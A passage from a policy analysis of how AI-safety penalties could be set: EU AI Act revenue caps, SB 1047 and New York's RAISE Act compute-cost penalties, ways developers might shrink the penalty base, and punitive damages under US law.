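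The other two distortions do carry over. The amount a developer saves by skipping a test has no fixed relation to its sales, margins or other businesses. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, owns the AI developer xAI. SpaceX says in its stock-market prospectus, the *S-1/A*, that it rents spare computing capacity to Anthropic. This income raises SpaceX's revenue without making xAI's Grok models more dangerous or their safety tests more expensive.

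Bageri and colleagues also observe that industries with high research costs pay larger fines relative to their profits. Frontier developers are an extreme case, since some make no profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). A fine on such a company's revenue comes out of its investors' money. The fine may still deter, but nobody can justify it as a way of taking back profit.

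### Developers with nothing to sell

A laboratory that has not launched a product has no turnover, however much it spends on training, so its maximum fine under Article 101 of the AI Act is the fixed €15 million. If it had a one-in-five chance of paying that maximum, its expected penalty would be €3 million, and it would save money by skipping a test that costs €10 million. Even if the European Commission always imposed the maximum, it would have to catch more than two in three offenders to make skipping the test cost more than running it.

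A model that a company uses only internally earns nothing directly, though it may do valuable work. A fine based on affected sales would then be zero, so a cap based on total turnover works better, because it counts the company's revenue from other products. But the European Commission can fine only a "provider", which the Act defines as someone who develops a model or system and places it on the market, or puts a system into service, "whether for payment or free of charge". That includes a company that gives its model away, but it may not include a laboratory that releases nothing, in which case the Commission could not fine the laboratory whatever the base.

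The European Commission has fined a firm for its part in cartels even though it had no sales in the market. AC-Treuhand, a consultancy, helped producers of heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics, to run two cartels. According to the Portuguese law firm MLGTS, it supplied them with sales data and offered to mediate their disputes, for a fee. AC-Treuhand had no stabiliser sales on which to base a percentage fine, so the Commission imposed two lump sums of €174,000 each. AC-Treuhand argued that the Commission could have based the fine on the fees it had charged. In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice disagreed and let the Commission depart from its guidelines, according to the law portal Lexgo.

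A company therefore cannot escape a competition fine just because it sells nothing in the affected market. But the authority then has to set the fine without a formula, and in this case it set a small one. The question has not yet come up for an AI developer without revenue. When it does, the Commission will be free to choose the amount, but only up to €15 million.

### Last year's turnover

Article 101, as published on the European Commission's website, refers to turnover "in the preceding financial year". For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, that can differ greatly from current turnover. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later. Four quarters at the earlier rate would total $5.6 billion, making the 3% cap $168 million, while four at the later rate would total $68 billion and raise the cap to about $2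 billion.

The gain from breaking a rule grows with current sales. Anthropic takes in $17 billion a quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a developer of that size skipped a test to release a new model one week earlier, and the model raised its revenue by a tenth, the extra week would bring in about $130 million. A one-in-five chance of a $168 million fine has an expected cost of about $34 million. The fine would deter the developer only if its profit margin on the extra sales were below about 26%.

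Article 101 does not specify which event the year must precede. In its 2025 decision against the social network X, under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the Commission used the year before the decision, and it will probably do the same here. In that case, a fine imposed on Anthropic on 31 December 2026 would depend on its 2025 turnover, and a fine imposed the next day on its 2026 turnover. The growth rates in Fortune's report imply that the company had taken in about $33 billion by the end of September 2026. One day's delay would therefore raise the maximum fine from perhaps $168 million to more than $1 billion.

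For the same reason, a growing developer's maximum fine rises while the Commission investigates. A company that skips a test in late 2026 and receives a decision in 2028 will face a cap based on its 2027 revenue. Low revenue last year should not reassure its managers if they expect sales to grow tenfold by then and take a fine two years away seriously. The lag mainly protects developers whose cases are decided quickly. It also gives a growing company a reason to settle early and a shrinking one a reason to delay.

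### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, which makes xAI the clearest test of whether an owner's other businesses count. SpaceX had revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). The investor Tunguz breaks this down into $11.4 billion from the satellite internet service Starlink, $4.1 billion from rockets and other space business, and $3.2 billion from AI, including X. A 3% penalty would be about $560 million if the whole group's revenue counts, but about $96 million if only the AI segment's does.

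The European Commission has already answered a similar question under the DSA. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the EU had warned X that it might count sales from Musk's other companies, including SpaceX and Neuralink. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) then fined X €120 million over its paid "verified" badges, its advertising archive and its refusal to give researchers data. It defined the provider of X as X's Irish subsidiary, two American holding companies and Musk himself. It held that the 6% cap depended on the worldwide turnover of everything in the economic unit that Musk ultimately controlled. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, describes this as using the tools of competition law to reach the people with decisive influence over a platform.

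The wider turnover made no visible difference to the fine. According to Bonini's *EU fines Elon Musk’s X 120 million euros for DSA violations* (2025), the explanation given in Brussels was that the sum reflected the nature of the infringements and not the company's total turnover. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called the fine lower than expected. The Commission noted that the three fines together stayed below 6% of the turnover of X Holdings alone, which implies that X Holdings had sales of at least €2 billion. The decision shows whose turnover the Commission thinks should set the cap, but offers little evidence of how much having a rich owner raises the fine.

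X.AI Holdings, one of the companies fined, has asked the EU courts to annul the decision. According to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), the company argues that the DSA does not let the Commission treat everyone with a shareholding or other link to a service as its provider. It also denies that Musk and the companies form a single economic unit.

Even if the Commission wins, its reasoning will not apply straightforwardly to the AI Act. The DSA does not define "provider", so the Commission could give the word its everyday meaning and include several companies. The AI Act defines a provider as a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body", which sounds more like one company than a group. The DSA also defines turnover by reference to EU merger law, which adds together the sales of parents, subsidiaries and sister companies. Article 101 of the AI Act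 has no such reference, so the Commission would have to rely instead on the reasoning of the ILVA privacy case.

The facts would help the Commission more than the wording would. EU courts presume that a parent controls a subsidiary it owns outright. SpaceX says in its prospectus that it has been installing a management team and a new organisational structure in its AI segment, so it would struggle to argue that xAI runs its own affairs. Musk also controls most of the votes in SpaceX, so if the Commission traced control up to him, it could add his other companies' revenue. Its preliminary findings against X listed SpaceX, Neuralink and The Boring Company, but not Tesla, whose sales are about five times those of SpaceX.

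Counting SpaceX's entire revenue looks like a clear case of the diversification distortion, since Starlink subscriptions have no bearing on whether Grok is safe. But the AI segment's own revenue is misleading too. Tunguz puts the segment's 2025 capital expenditure at $12.7 billion, four times its sales, so most of that money had to come from elsewhere. Before the merger, the other sources were mainly investors, and they now include the rest of SpaceX. An owner's resources are relevant to the danger because they help determine how large a model its subsidiary can train, but they are a crude measure of it.

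### Companies that disappear before they pay

German sausage makers escaped their fines through a loophole that became known as the "sausage gap". In 2014 Germany's competition authority fined 21 of them a total of €338 million for fixing prices, as Fox Business' *Germany* reports. German law at the time attached the fine to a particular company, so the authority could not collect if that company ceased to exist. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the manufacturer Tönnies moved the liable companies' main assets to other parts of its group and then let those companies disappear.

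Other groups reorganised with the same result. Germany's competition authority had to revoke a €99.6 million fine on Bell Deutschland and smaller fines on two other firms (Bundeskartellamt, 2017). In all, it lost about €238 million in fines, or 70% of the original total. A 2017 amendment closed the gap for new cases by making controlling parent companies liable.

EU competition law already had a rule against this, called economic continuity. If a business carries on under a new identity, the new company answers for the old one's fines. Linklaters' *The CJEU finds that economic successors are liable for cartel damages claims* explains that the Court of Justice extended the rule to compensation for victims in 2019. The Finnish city of Vantaa brought the case after buying asphalt from members of a cartel. By the time it sued, several of them had gone into voluntary liquidation and their sole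 shareholders, including the construction group Skanska, had taken over their assets, according to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn. In *Vantaan kaupunki v Skanska Industrial Solutions Oy and Others* (2019), the court held the shareholder companies liable. The reason, according to a commentary published by Wolters Kluwer, is that a business should not escape liability by changing its identity in a restructuring.

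An AI developer could try the same thing by moving its models, staff and contracts to a new company and winding up the old one. No developer has yet been fined under the AI Act. Whether the move worked would again depend on what "provider" means. The courts developed economic continuity from the concept of an undertaking, and if a provider is a single legal person, its successor could argue that it never infringed anything. X.AI Holdings already makes a related complaint in court, that the Commission fined it for a period before it was incorporated.

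The old company could also reduce its maximum fine without ceasing to exist. If it transferred its business early enough to have no sales in the year before the decision, and the court counted only its own turnover, the maximum would fall to €15 million. The EU could prevent both manoeuvres by amending Article 101 to cover successors and to use the merger-law definition of turnover. That would be safer than waiting for a court to read those rules into the present text.

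### Moving, hiding and reclassifying revenue

A developer could also book its sales through a sister company without restructuring its group, though so far this is only a possibility. The move would fail under the DSA, whose definition of turnover includes sister companies, but it might work under the AI Act.

X has already withheld turnover figures from the Commission, which asked for the turnover of the whole economic unit under Musk but received only that of X Holdings. The missing figures were not public either, so the Commission showed instead that its fines stayed within 6% of X Holdings' turnover. Nothing in the decision suggests that the missing figures lowered the fines, but the Commission would have needed them to justify much larger ones. It will have less trouble with SpaceX, which had to publish its accounts for its stock-market listing. Threatening other developers with a fine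 for withholding information may not help much, because the cap on that fine depends on the same turnover.

When a developer sells through a cloud company, its reported revenue depends on how it accounts for the cloud company's share. Suppose customers pay €10 billion for a developer's models through a cloud platform, which keeps €2 billion. The developer may report the full €10 billion as revenue and the €2 billion as a cost (gross reporting), or only the €8 billion it receives (net reporting). Its profit is the same either way, but a fine of 3% of revenue would be €300 million under gross reporting and €240 million under net. Under accounting rules, the method depends mainly on which company controls the service before it reaches the customer. The developer can't just pick the lower figure, but it can negotiate a contract that makes the cloud company the seller.

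The merger-law definition of turnover, which the Commission quoted in the X decision, allows a company to deduct sales rebates, value added tax and other taxes directly related to turnover. It does not mention a partner's share. If that definition applied, a developer that is itself the seller would therefore probably have to count the full €10 billion. Courts do hear disputes over which sales count. According to Bageri and colleagues, a British tribunal substantially cut the fines on a cartel of construction recruiters in 2011 because the authority had used the wrong measure of affected sales. There is no known case of an AI developer rewriting its cloud contracts to reduce a fine, and developers would have little reason to do so.

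Companies that depend on investors want to report more revenue. Axios reported that SpaceX was seeking a valuation of $1.75 trillion, about 94 times its 2025 revenue. Reporting €2 billion less revenue would cut the developer's maximum fine by €60 million, which is worth €12 million if the chance of paying is one in five. But if investors valued the developer at only ten times its revenue, and did not realize that only the bookkeeping had changed, it would lose €20 billion in market value. Moving sales to a sister company is more tempting, because the group's consolidated revenue stays the same.

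## Penalties based on the cost of training compute

A developer pays to train a model long before the model brings in any revenue. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, through months of calculation on thousands of specialised chips. California's SB 1047 would have based a penalty on the cost of that calculation, and a New York bill proposed a similar penalty a year later, but neither penalty became law.

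### SB 1047's formula

Under SB 1047's caps of 10% and 30% of compute cost, a developer whose model took $500 million of compute, priced at cloud rates at the time of training, would have faced a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation and up to $150 million for a later one. AGORA's copy of the final text gives no method for choosing a sum below the cap.

The bill applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication) at a cost of more than $100 million, so the cap for a first violation involving such a model was always above $10 million. The bill also covered some models that a company makes by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. The base for these models is unclear. If a company spent $20 million fine-tuning a model that had cost $500 million to train, the 10% cap could be $2 million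 or $52 million, depending on whether the original training cost counts.

The penalty must exceed $50 million to deter the developer in the running example. A penalty of 10% of the cost of training compute exceeds that only if the compute cost more than $500 million. But the penalty also required harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If one in ten skipped tests led to either, the developer's chance of paying would fall from one in five to one in fifty, and the penalty would deter it only if the compute cost more than $5 billion.

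### How the base changed

The bill originally based penalties on the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and only later on compute cost. The version of 20 March 2024 capped the penalty at 10% of development cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), gives no reason for this choice, but it does report why the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, used compute to decide which models to cover. He argued that a model's average performance rises predictably with the compute used to train it. The largest models of the time had used about 10²⁵ operations and already showed warning signs in safety tests, so he thought it prudent to test models trained with ten times as much compute.

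That argument would also support basing penalties on compute, since it treats compute as a rough measure of danger. But a coalition led by CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, told the Senate committee that a model's size is a poor guide to its risk. It argued that the bill would burden large models that were built responsibly and miss small ones that were dangerous. CalChamber also called the penalties excessively harsh.

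By June, the bill's coverage depended on the cost of compute at cloud prices, but its penalty still depended on development cost (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). Wiener had promised to rework the enforcement provisions with the Assembly's judiciary committee. The two houses passed the bill on 28 and 29 August (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024), and by then the penalty was also based on compute cost.

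The change from development cost to compute cost probably made the penalty easier to calculate, but it also made the base smaller. A court would have needed the company's accounts to establish development cost, and a rule for deciding which data purchases, experiments and abandoned models belonged to the model in question. For compute cost, it needs to know roughly which chips the developer used, how many and for how long.

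The March version, as the Senate committee describes it, required harm or an imminent threat before the attorney general could obtain damages or an order to delete a model, but it listed the penalty separately, without that condition. The final text applied the condition to the penalty and let the attorney general seek an injunction for any violation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He was criticising the bill's test for which models it covered, but the same objection applies to a penalty based on compute.

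New York's version was stricter in that it fined breaches of the safety and reporting duties, apparently even when they caused no harm. As Assembly member Alex Bores introduced it in March 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set fines of up to 5% of total compute costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones, according to MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025). The bill also required yearly reports from outside auditors, including an updated total of the developer's compute costs, which would have given the attorney general a starting figure. If "total" meant spending on all of a developer's frontier models, a company with four $500 million models would have faced a first fine of up to $100 million.

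Before the legislature passed the bill that June, it replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. These equal 10% and 30% of $100 million, the cost above which the Act covered a model.

### The case for compute cost

Basing penalties on compute cost allows large fines for developers that have no revenue. A laboratory that has spent $1 billion on training compute and earned nothing would face a first penalty of up to $100 million under SB 1047's formula, compared with a maximum of €15 million under the EU's AI Act.

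The cost of training compute is also harder to manipulate than revenue. Booking sales through a sister company, or delaying the penalty decision until after a year of low revenue, would not change how much compute went into the model. Because the base is fixed once training ends, a fast-growing company and a shrinking one owe the same penalty for the same model.

Compute cost is also loosely related to risk, since larger models tend to be more capable, as Wiener argued, and some of those capabilities are dangerous. It also roughly indicates how tempting an early release is, because a company that spends $500 million on training presumably expects to earn more than that from the model. Last year's revenue doesn't indicate this for a new model.

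Outsiders can estimate compute cost from the number of chips, the length of training and the power supply. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 had cost about $490 million to train. In a 2024 study, Epoch found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. If that growth continued, a run comparable to Grok 4's a year later would have cost about $1.2 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in a 2024 interview with the *New York Times* that models trained in 2025 and 2026 would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

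| Estimate | Compute cost | Cap at 10% | Cap at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | $490 million | $49 million | $147 million |
| Epoch's trend, extended to mid-2026 | $1.2 billion | $120 million | $360 million |
| Amodei's 2024 forecast for 2025–26 | $5–10 billion | $0.5–1 billion | $1.5–3 billion |

On these figures, even the highest penalty for a first violation, $49 million, would have been slightly too small to deter xAI from skipping the $10 million test. A one-in-five chance of paying it has an expected cost of $9.8 million. The 2026 figures are a projection and a forecast, and they differ by a factor of four to eight. They are good enough to show whether a penalty would be trivial, but a court would need better evidence.

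SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers buying enough compute to train a covered model, record when they used it, and keep the records for seven years for the attorney general. But a developer that trains in its own data centre has no rental company to keep such records, and several of the largest developers own their data centres.

A penalty based on compute cost can be small for a successful company. At Anthropic's latest rate of sales, the AI Act's revenue-based cap would be about $2 billion, while a penalty of 10% of the cost of a $1.2 billion training run would be $120 million.

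### What New York's definition left out

The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 contains the most careful legal definition of compute cost so far. According to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), compute cost meant "the cost incurred to pay for compute used in the final training run", as "reasonably assessed" by the developer using average published US cloud prices at the start of training. The Act used this definition to decide which models and developers it covered, not to set the fine, but a law that based penalties on compute cost would need a similar one.

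The words "final training run" exclude most of what a developer spends on compute. Before the final run, engineers train many smaller models to test designs, and some large runs fail. Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, mostly on research and development, and that the final runs of its released models accounted for a minority of that research and development spending.

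The best-known example comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its technical report on the V3 model, published in December 2024, gave a training cost of $5.576 million, which many readers took for the cost of building a leading model. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and stated in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated soon afterwards that the company had invested more than $500 million in chips, but those chips served many projects, so that figure is not the cost of V3 either. A penalty of 10% of the published cost would have been about $558,000.

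It is also unclear where the final run begins, because developers usually train a model in stages. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. It later practises tasks while a scoring system rewards good results, a method known as reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1 was V3 with more training of this kind, and DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the extra training cost $294,000. The compute cost of R1 is therefore $294,000 if the final run covers only that training, or about $5.9 million if it includes the stages before it.

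The difference can be far greater for larger models. When xAI launched Grok 4, it indicated that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for initial training. If a court counted only the initial training, the $490 million base would fall by about half, and the 10% cap would drop from $49 million to about $25 million.

Using cloud prices prevents a developer from claiming that its own chips cost it almost nothing, but those prices vary. The same chip can cost several times as much from one provider as from another, and customers who commit for years pay much less than the published hourly rate. At $3 an hour instead of $2, DeepSeek's run would have cost $8.4 million. Google designs its own chips and publishes the prices at which it rents them out, so the "market price" used for its models would largely be Google's own price.

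These choices matter more when the developer makes them. New York's definition required the assessment to be reasonable, which would rule out an absurd figure but not the lowest defensible one. SB 1047 also let developers assess the cost when deciding whether the law covered a model, but its penalty clause did not mention the developer's assessment. A court would presumably have decided the figure itself, with help from experts on both sides.

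### Splitting and distilling

A developer could exploit the definition by splitting its training. Suppose it trains a model in three stages of $90 million each and treats each stage as a new model built on the last. The compute for the finished model cost $270 million in total, but the final run cost $90 million. The 10% cap would then be $9 million instead of $27 million, and a law that covers only models costing more than $100 million might not apply at all.

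Distillation reduces the base further. A developer uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one that performs nearly as well. If the large model cost $1 billion and the small one $20 million, and the developer releases only the small one, a 10% penalty on the released model is $2 million. A penalty that also counted the large model would be $102 million. This can happen even if the developer isn't trying to reduce the penalty, since companies already distil their best models to make cheaper products. MultiState gives OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples.

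New York's RAISE Act, as passed, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation alone cost more than $5 million. But its duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that only distilled other firms' models, at $6 million each, would have had to distil 17 before the Act applied to it. The distillation clause also covered only "supervised" techniques, in which the small model learns from examples, so it might have missed a developer that used the large model to score the small one's answers during reinforcement learning.

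Penalties based on training compute are also hard to apply when a small model is distilled from another company's model, because the other company paid for the compute that made the small model capable. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's answers. If that is true, DeepSeek's training cost was low partly because of OpenAI's spending, but it would be odd to fine DeepSeek a share of what OpenAI spent.

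SB 1047 had no distillation clause, but its March version more broadly covered any model expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations. The Senate committee asked who would choose the benchmarks for that comparison, and by June a $100 million threshold for training cost had replaced it. The new test was clearer, but it exempted any developer that could reach the same capabilities for less than that.

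Small amounts of further training can also change what a model will do. The Assembly committee compared a leaked figure for GPT-4's original training, 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), with OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. The second figure is 65 million times smaller. A company that removed a model's safeguards this way would spend almost nothing on compute, so a penalty based on its own spending would be close to zero.

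### Why New York switched to revenue

New York dropped the compute-cost test before it could take effect. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with the legislature. She signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, Wiley reports. The amended Act applies from 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

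The main reason was consistency with California. SB 53, the narrower law California enacted in 2025 after SB 1047 failed, already used that figure. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two revenue thresholds as identical, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) presents the last-minute changes as an attempt to match SB 53. Neither law firm suggests that legislators had found compute cost too hard to measure. Still, it is harder to measure than revenue, which most companies know exactly, because engineers could honestly disagree about the cost of a final training run.

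The amendment fixed the problem of the final run, but only for counting operations. A frontier model is now one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. SB 53 also adds up the original training and later modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Splitting a run into three stages therefore no longer lowers the count. A future compute-based penalty could use this rule and multiply total operations by a price that the regulator publishes each year, so that the penalty would no longer depend on the developer's own assessment.

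Dropping the dollar test had the further advantage that falling compute prices could no longer exempt large models. Epoch put Grok 4's training at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so at the same cost per operation a model trained with 10²⁶ would have cost about $98 million. Both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have excluded that model, although it would have used about ten times as much compute as the largest models in early 2024. The Assembly committee had warned in its analysis that falling prices might one day exclude such models and that only the legislature could then correct the threshold.

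The revenue test created its own gap in enforcement. A laboratory that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million must still report serious incidents and publish basic information about any model it releases, but the Act's general penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Under the compute-cost test, the same laboratory would have been a large developer once it had spent enough on training.

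### What the penalty does to the price of compute

A penalty on compute cost also affects how much compute a developer buys. Let *K* be the market value of the compute it uses and *V*(*K*) the amount it expects to earn from the resulting model, before paying for compute. If it plans to break the rule, it expects to pay a penalty of *r* × *K* with probability *p*. Its expected profit is

*V*(*K*) − *K* − *prK* = *V*(*K*) − (1 + *pr*) × *K*.

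The developer keeps buying compute until another dollar's worth would add no more to its earnings than it costs. Without a penalty, it stops when *V*′(*K*) = 1, where *V*′(*K*) is the extra earnings from one more dollar of compute. With the penalty, it stops when

*V*′(*K*) = 1 + *pr*.

The penalty therefore works like a tax on compute. With *p* at one in five, compute costs the developer 2% more when *r* is 10%, and 6% more at the 30% rate for later violations.

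A developer that obeys the rule pays no such tax, apart from the risk of a mistaken penalty. It pays *c*, the cost of the test, so its profit is *V*(*K*) − *K* − *c*. It will generally obey if *c* is less than *prK*, which is true when *K* is above about $500 million, the same threshold as before. The exact threshold is slightly higher, because a developer that plans to violate the rule can also save a little by buying less compute. A developer below the threshold skips the test and trains a slightly smaller model.

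How much the penalty shrinks a training run depends on how quickly the benefits of compute diminish. If earnings rise with the logarithm of compute, so that each doubling adds the same amount, a 2% tax reduces a $400 million run to about $392 million. This is unlikely to make the model noticeably safer or less useful. The effect would be larger in a country that caught half of all offenders and charged them 30% of their compute cost, which would raise the expected cost of compute by 15%.

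A developer has far more reason to reduce the compute that the law counts than the compute it actually uses. In the distillation example, releasing the $20 million model instead of the $1 billion one lowers the expected penalty from $20 million to $400,000, if the law doesn't count the larger model's compute. The developer keeps nearly all the capability and doesn't have to change its safety work.

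Genuine efficiency gains also lower the penalty, whether or not the cheaper model is safer. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, a developer could match today's model in two years with an eighth of the compute. Its maximum penalty would also fall to an eighth, or lower if chip prices dropped, although the model could do just as much damage.

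The base also includes compute that developers spend on making models safer. Much of the training that teaches a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, for instance, is reinforcement learning. If a developer adds $20 million of such training to a $500 million model, a 10% penalty rises from $50 million to $52 million. If the developer has a one-in-five chance of paying, the expected penalty rises by $400,000.

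Safety training may also make a penalty less likely, especially under a law like SB 1047, where the violation had to cause harm or an imminent threat. In this example, the developer benefits if the extra training lowers its chance of paying from 20% to below about 19.2%. Effective safety training should easily achieve that reduction. The tax falls mainly on work whose benefits are uncertain or that does not reduce the chance of a penalty, which may include early research on methods that no regulator yet asks for.

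Legislators could exempt safety training from the base, but developers would then have a reason to label as much training as possible as safety training. The label would often be hard to dispute, because the same reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow instructions more accurately and to refuse dangerous ones. Safety tests are less of a problem, because running a finished model to see what it can do isn't training. Under SB 1047's wording, a developer could have tested as much as it liked without raising its maximum penalty.

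## Damages in proportion to the harm caused

Revenue and compute cost are settled before anyone is hurt, but damages depend on the injury. A court adds up the victim's loss and orders whoever is responsible to pay for it. This approach has support in Washington. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new safety rules.

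A developer that expects to pay for a $400 million blackout has a reason to count the damage as its own cost, regardless of its sales or training budget. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in a 2025 post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability therefore scales automatically with risk, so legislators do not first have to agree on how dangerous AI is.

### Negligence and strict liability

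Under negligence, a company pays for the harm it causes only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was.

Suppose a model has a 12% chance of helping someone cause a $400 million blackout, and the $10 million test in the running example lowers that chance to 2%. The test then prevents $40 million of expected harm, as before. A second test would cost another $12 million and halve the remaining risk.

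| Precaution | Cost | Chance of blackout | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | $0 | 12% | $48m | $48m |
| One test | $10m | 2% | $8m | $18m |
| Two tests | $22m | 1% | $4m | $26m |

One test is best for society. Under strict liability the developer bears everything in the last column, so it also prefers one test. Under negligence, a court that compares costs with benefits will demand the first test but not the second. The developer can spend $10 million on the first test and owe nothing if a blackout happens, or skip it and face $48 million in expected damages. Both rules lead the developer to run one test, provided that victims always collect and the developer can pay.

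Negligence and strict liability lead to different results when the court doesn't know what precautions the developer could have taken. Weil wrote in the magazine Noema that developers are currently liable only if they fail to adopt well-established precautions. If the test is new and no competitor uses it, a victim may be unable to show that a reasonable company would have run it. A developer liable only for negligence can then skip the test and owe nothing. Under strict liability, skipping it still costs the developer $30 million more than running it, so developers have a reason to look for precautions that nobody yet requires.

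The two rules also lead to different decisions about releasing the model. Suppose it would earn $15 million before the cost of testing. Under negligence, the developer runs one test, releases the model and makes a profit of $5 million, leaving other people with an expected loss of $8 million. Under strict liability, the developer's costs would be $18 million, so it doesn't release the model. That is the right result if the model would bring no benefit beyond the $15 million.

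Strict liability may prevent releases that are worth more than they cost. Suppose a release is worth $15 million to the developer and another $10 million to users, who don't pay for that extra benefit. If it costs $18 million, strict liability prevents it, even though its total value is $25 million. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence partly because developers don't collect all the benefits of their models. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, would limit strict liability to catastrophic harm caused by frontier models. That limit seems sensible if the developer can pay, but Ramakrishnan objects that the developer could not pay for the largest catastrophes.

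### Dividing the harm by the chance of paying

Victims do not always collect. Some never learn that an AI model was involved, some can't prove it and some don't sue. Let *p* be the fraction of accidents for which the developer ends up paying, *H* the harm from an accident and *D* the damages. If a precaution lowers the chance of an accident by *q*, it saves society *q* × *H* and saves a strictly liable developer *q* × *p* × *D*. The developer's saving matches society's when

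*p* × *D* = *H*, or *D* = *H* / *p*.

This matches Polinsky and Shavell's formula for fines, which they apply to damages in *Punitive Damages* (1998). The victim's compensation is *H*, so the punitive part is *D* − *H*, or *H* × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

In the example, *q* is ten percentage points. If the developer pays for one blackout in five and owes only compensation, the test saves it $8 million in expected damages but costs $10 million, so it skips the test. The correct damages are $2 billion, with $400 million in compensation and $1.6 billion in punitive damages. This is ten times the $200 million fine calculated earlier for skipping the test, because only one skipped test in ten leads to an extra blackout.

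The multiplier does not depend on how badly the developer behaved, except where the behaviour affects *p*. A company that conceals its part in an accident should face a high multiplier because concealment usually works. If everyone can see who caused the harm, the multiplier should be close to one. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Everyone knew the oil was Exxon's, so by their reasoning punitive damages were not justified.

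Without a multiplier, a developer under strict liability will run the first test only if victims collect for more than 25% of blackouts. Under negligence, the threshold is only about 21%, because a careful developer avoids the whole $48 million in expected damages, not just the $40 million that the test prevents. But victims who also have to prove carelessness will collect less often, which probably outweighs the lower threshold.

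### The limits on punitive damages

American courts do not use this formula. Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious, reckless or similarly blameworthy conduct, and the Supreme Court has limited their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had exposed a customer to a judgment far above his policy limit by refusing to settle claims against him. The Utah courts awarded $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional, and that the limit may be one to one where the compensation is substantial.

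Utah's highest court had defended the award with an argument similar to Polinsky and Shavell's, saying that State Farm would be punished in only one case out of 50,000. Taken literally, that figure would justify damages of $50 billion for a $1 million injury. The formula also depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the argument had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. The multiplier does almost exactly that, since the victims who collect also receive the damages that other victims never claimed.

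In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), a case about the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, the US Supreme Court cut punitive damages from $2.5 billion to $507.5 million, equal to the compensatory damages. The ruling binds only courts applying federal maritime law, and the justices recognised that misconduct that is hard to detect can call for a higher ratio of punitive to compensatory damages.

If the highest allowed ratio is *k*, total damages cannot exceed (1 + *k*) × *H*, so they can reach *H* / *p* only when *p* is at least 1 / (1 + *k*). That minimum is 10% for a ratio of nine and 50% for a ratio of one. Lower damages can still deter. With a one-to-one ratio, the developer in the example would face $800 million in damages, so the $10 million test would still be worthwhile, saving it $16 million. But the developer would skip a $30 million precaution with the same $40 million benefit.

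### A fixed price per unit of harm

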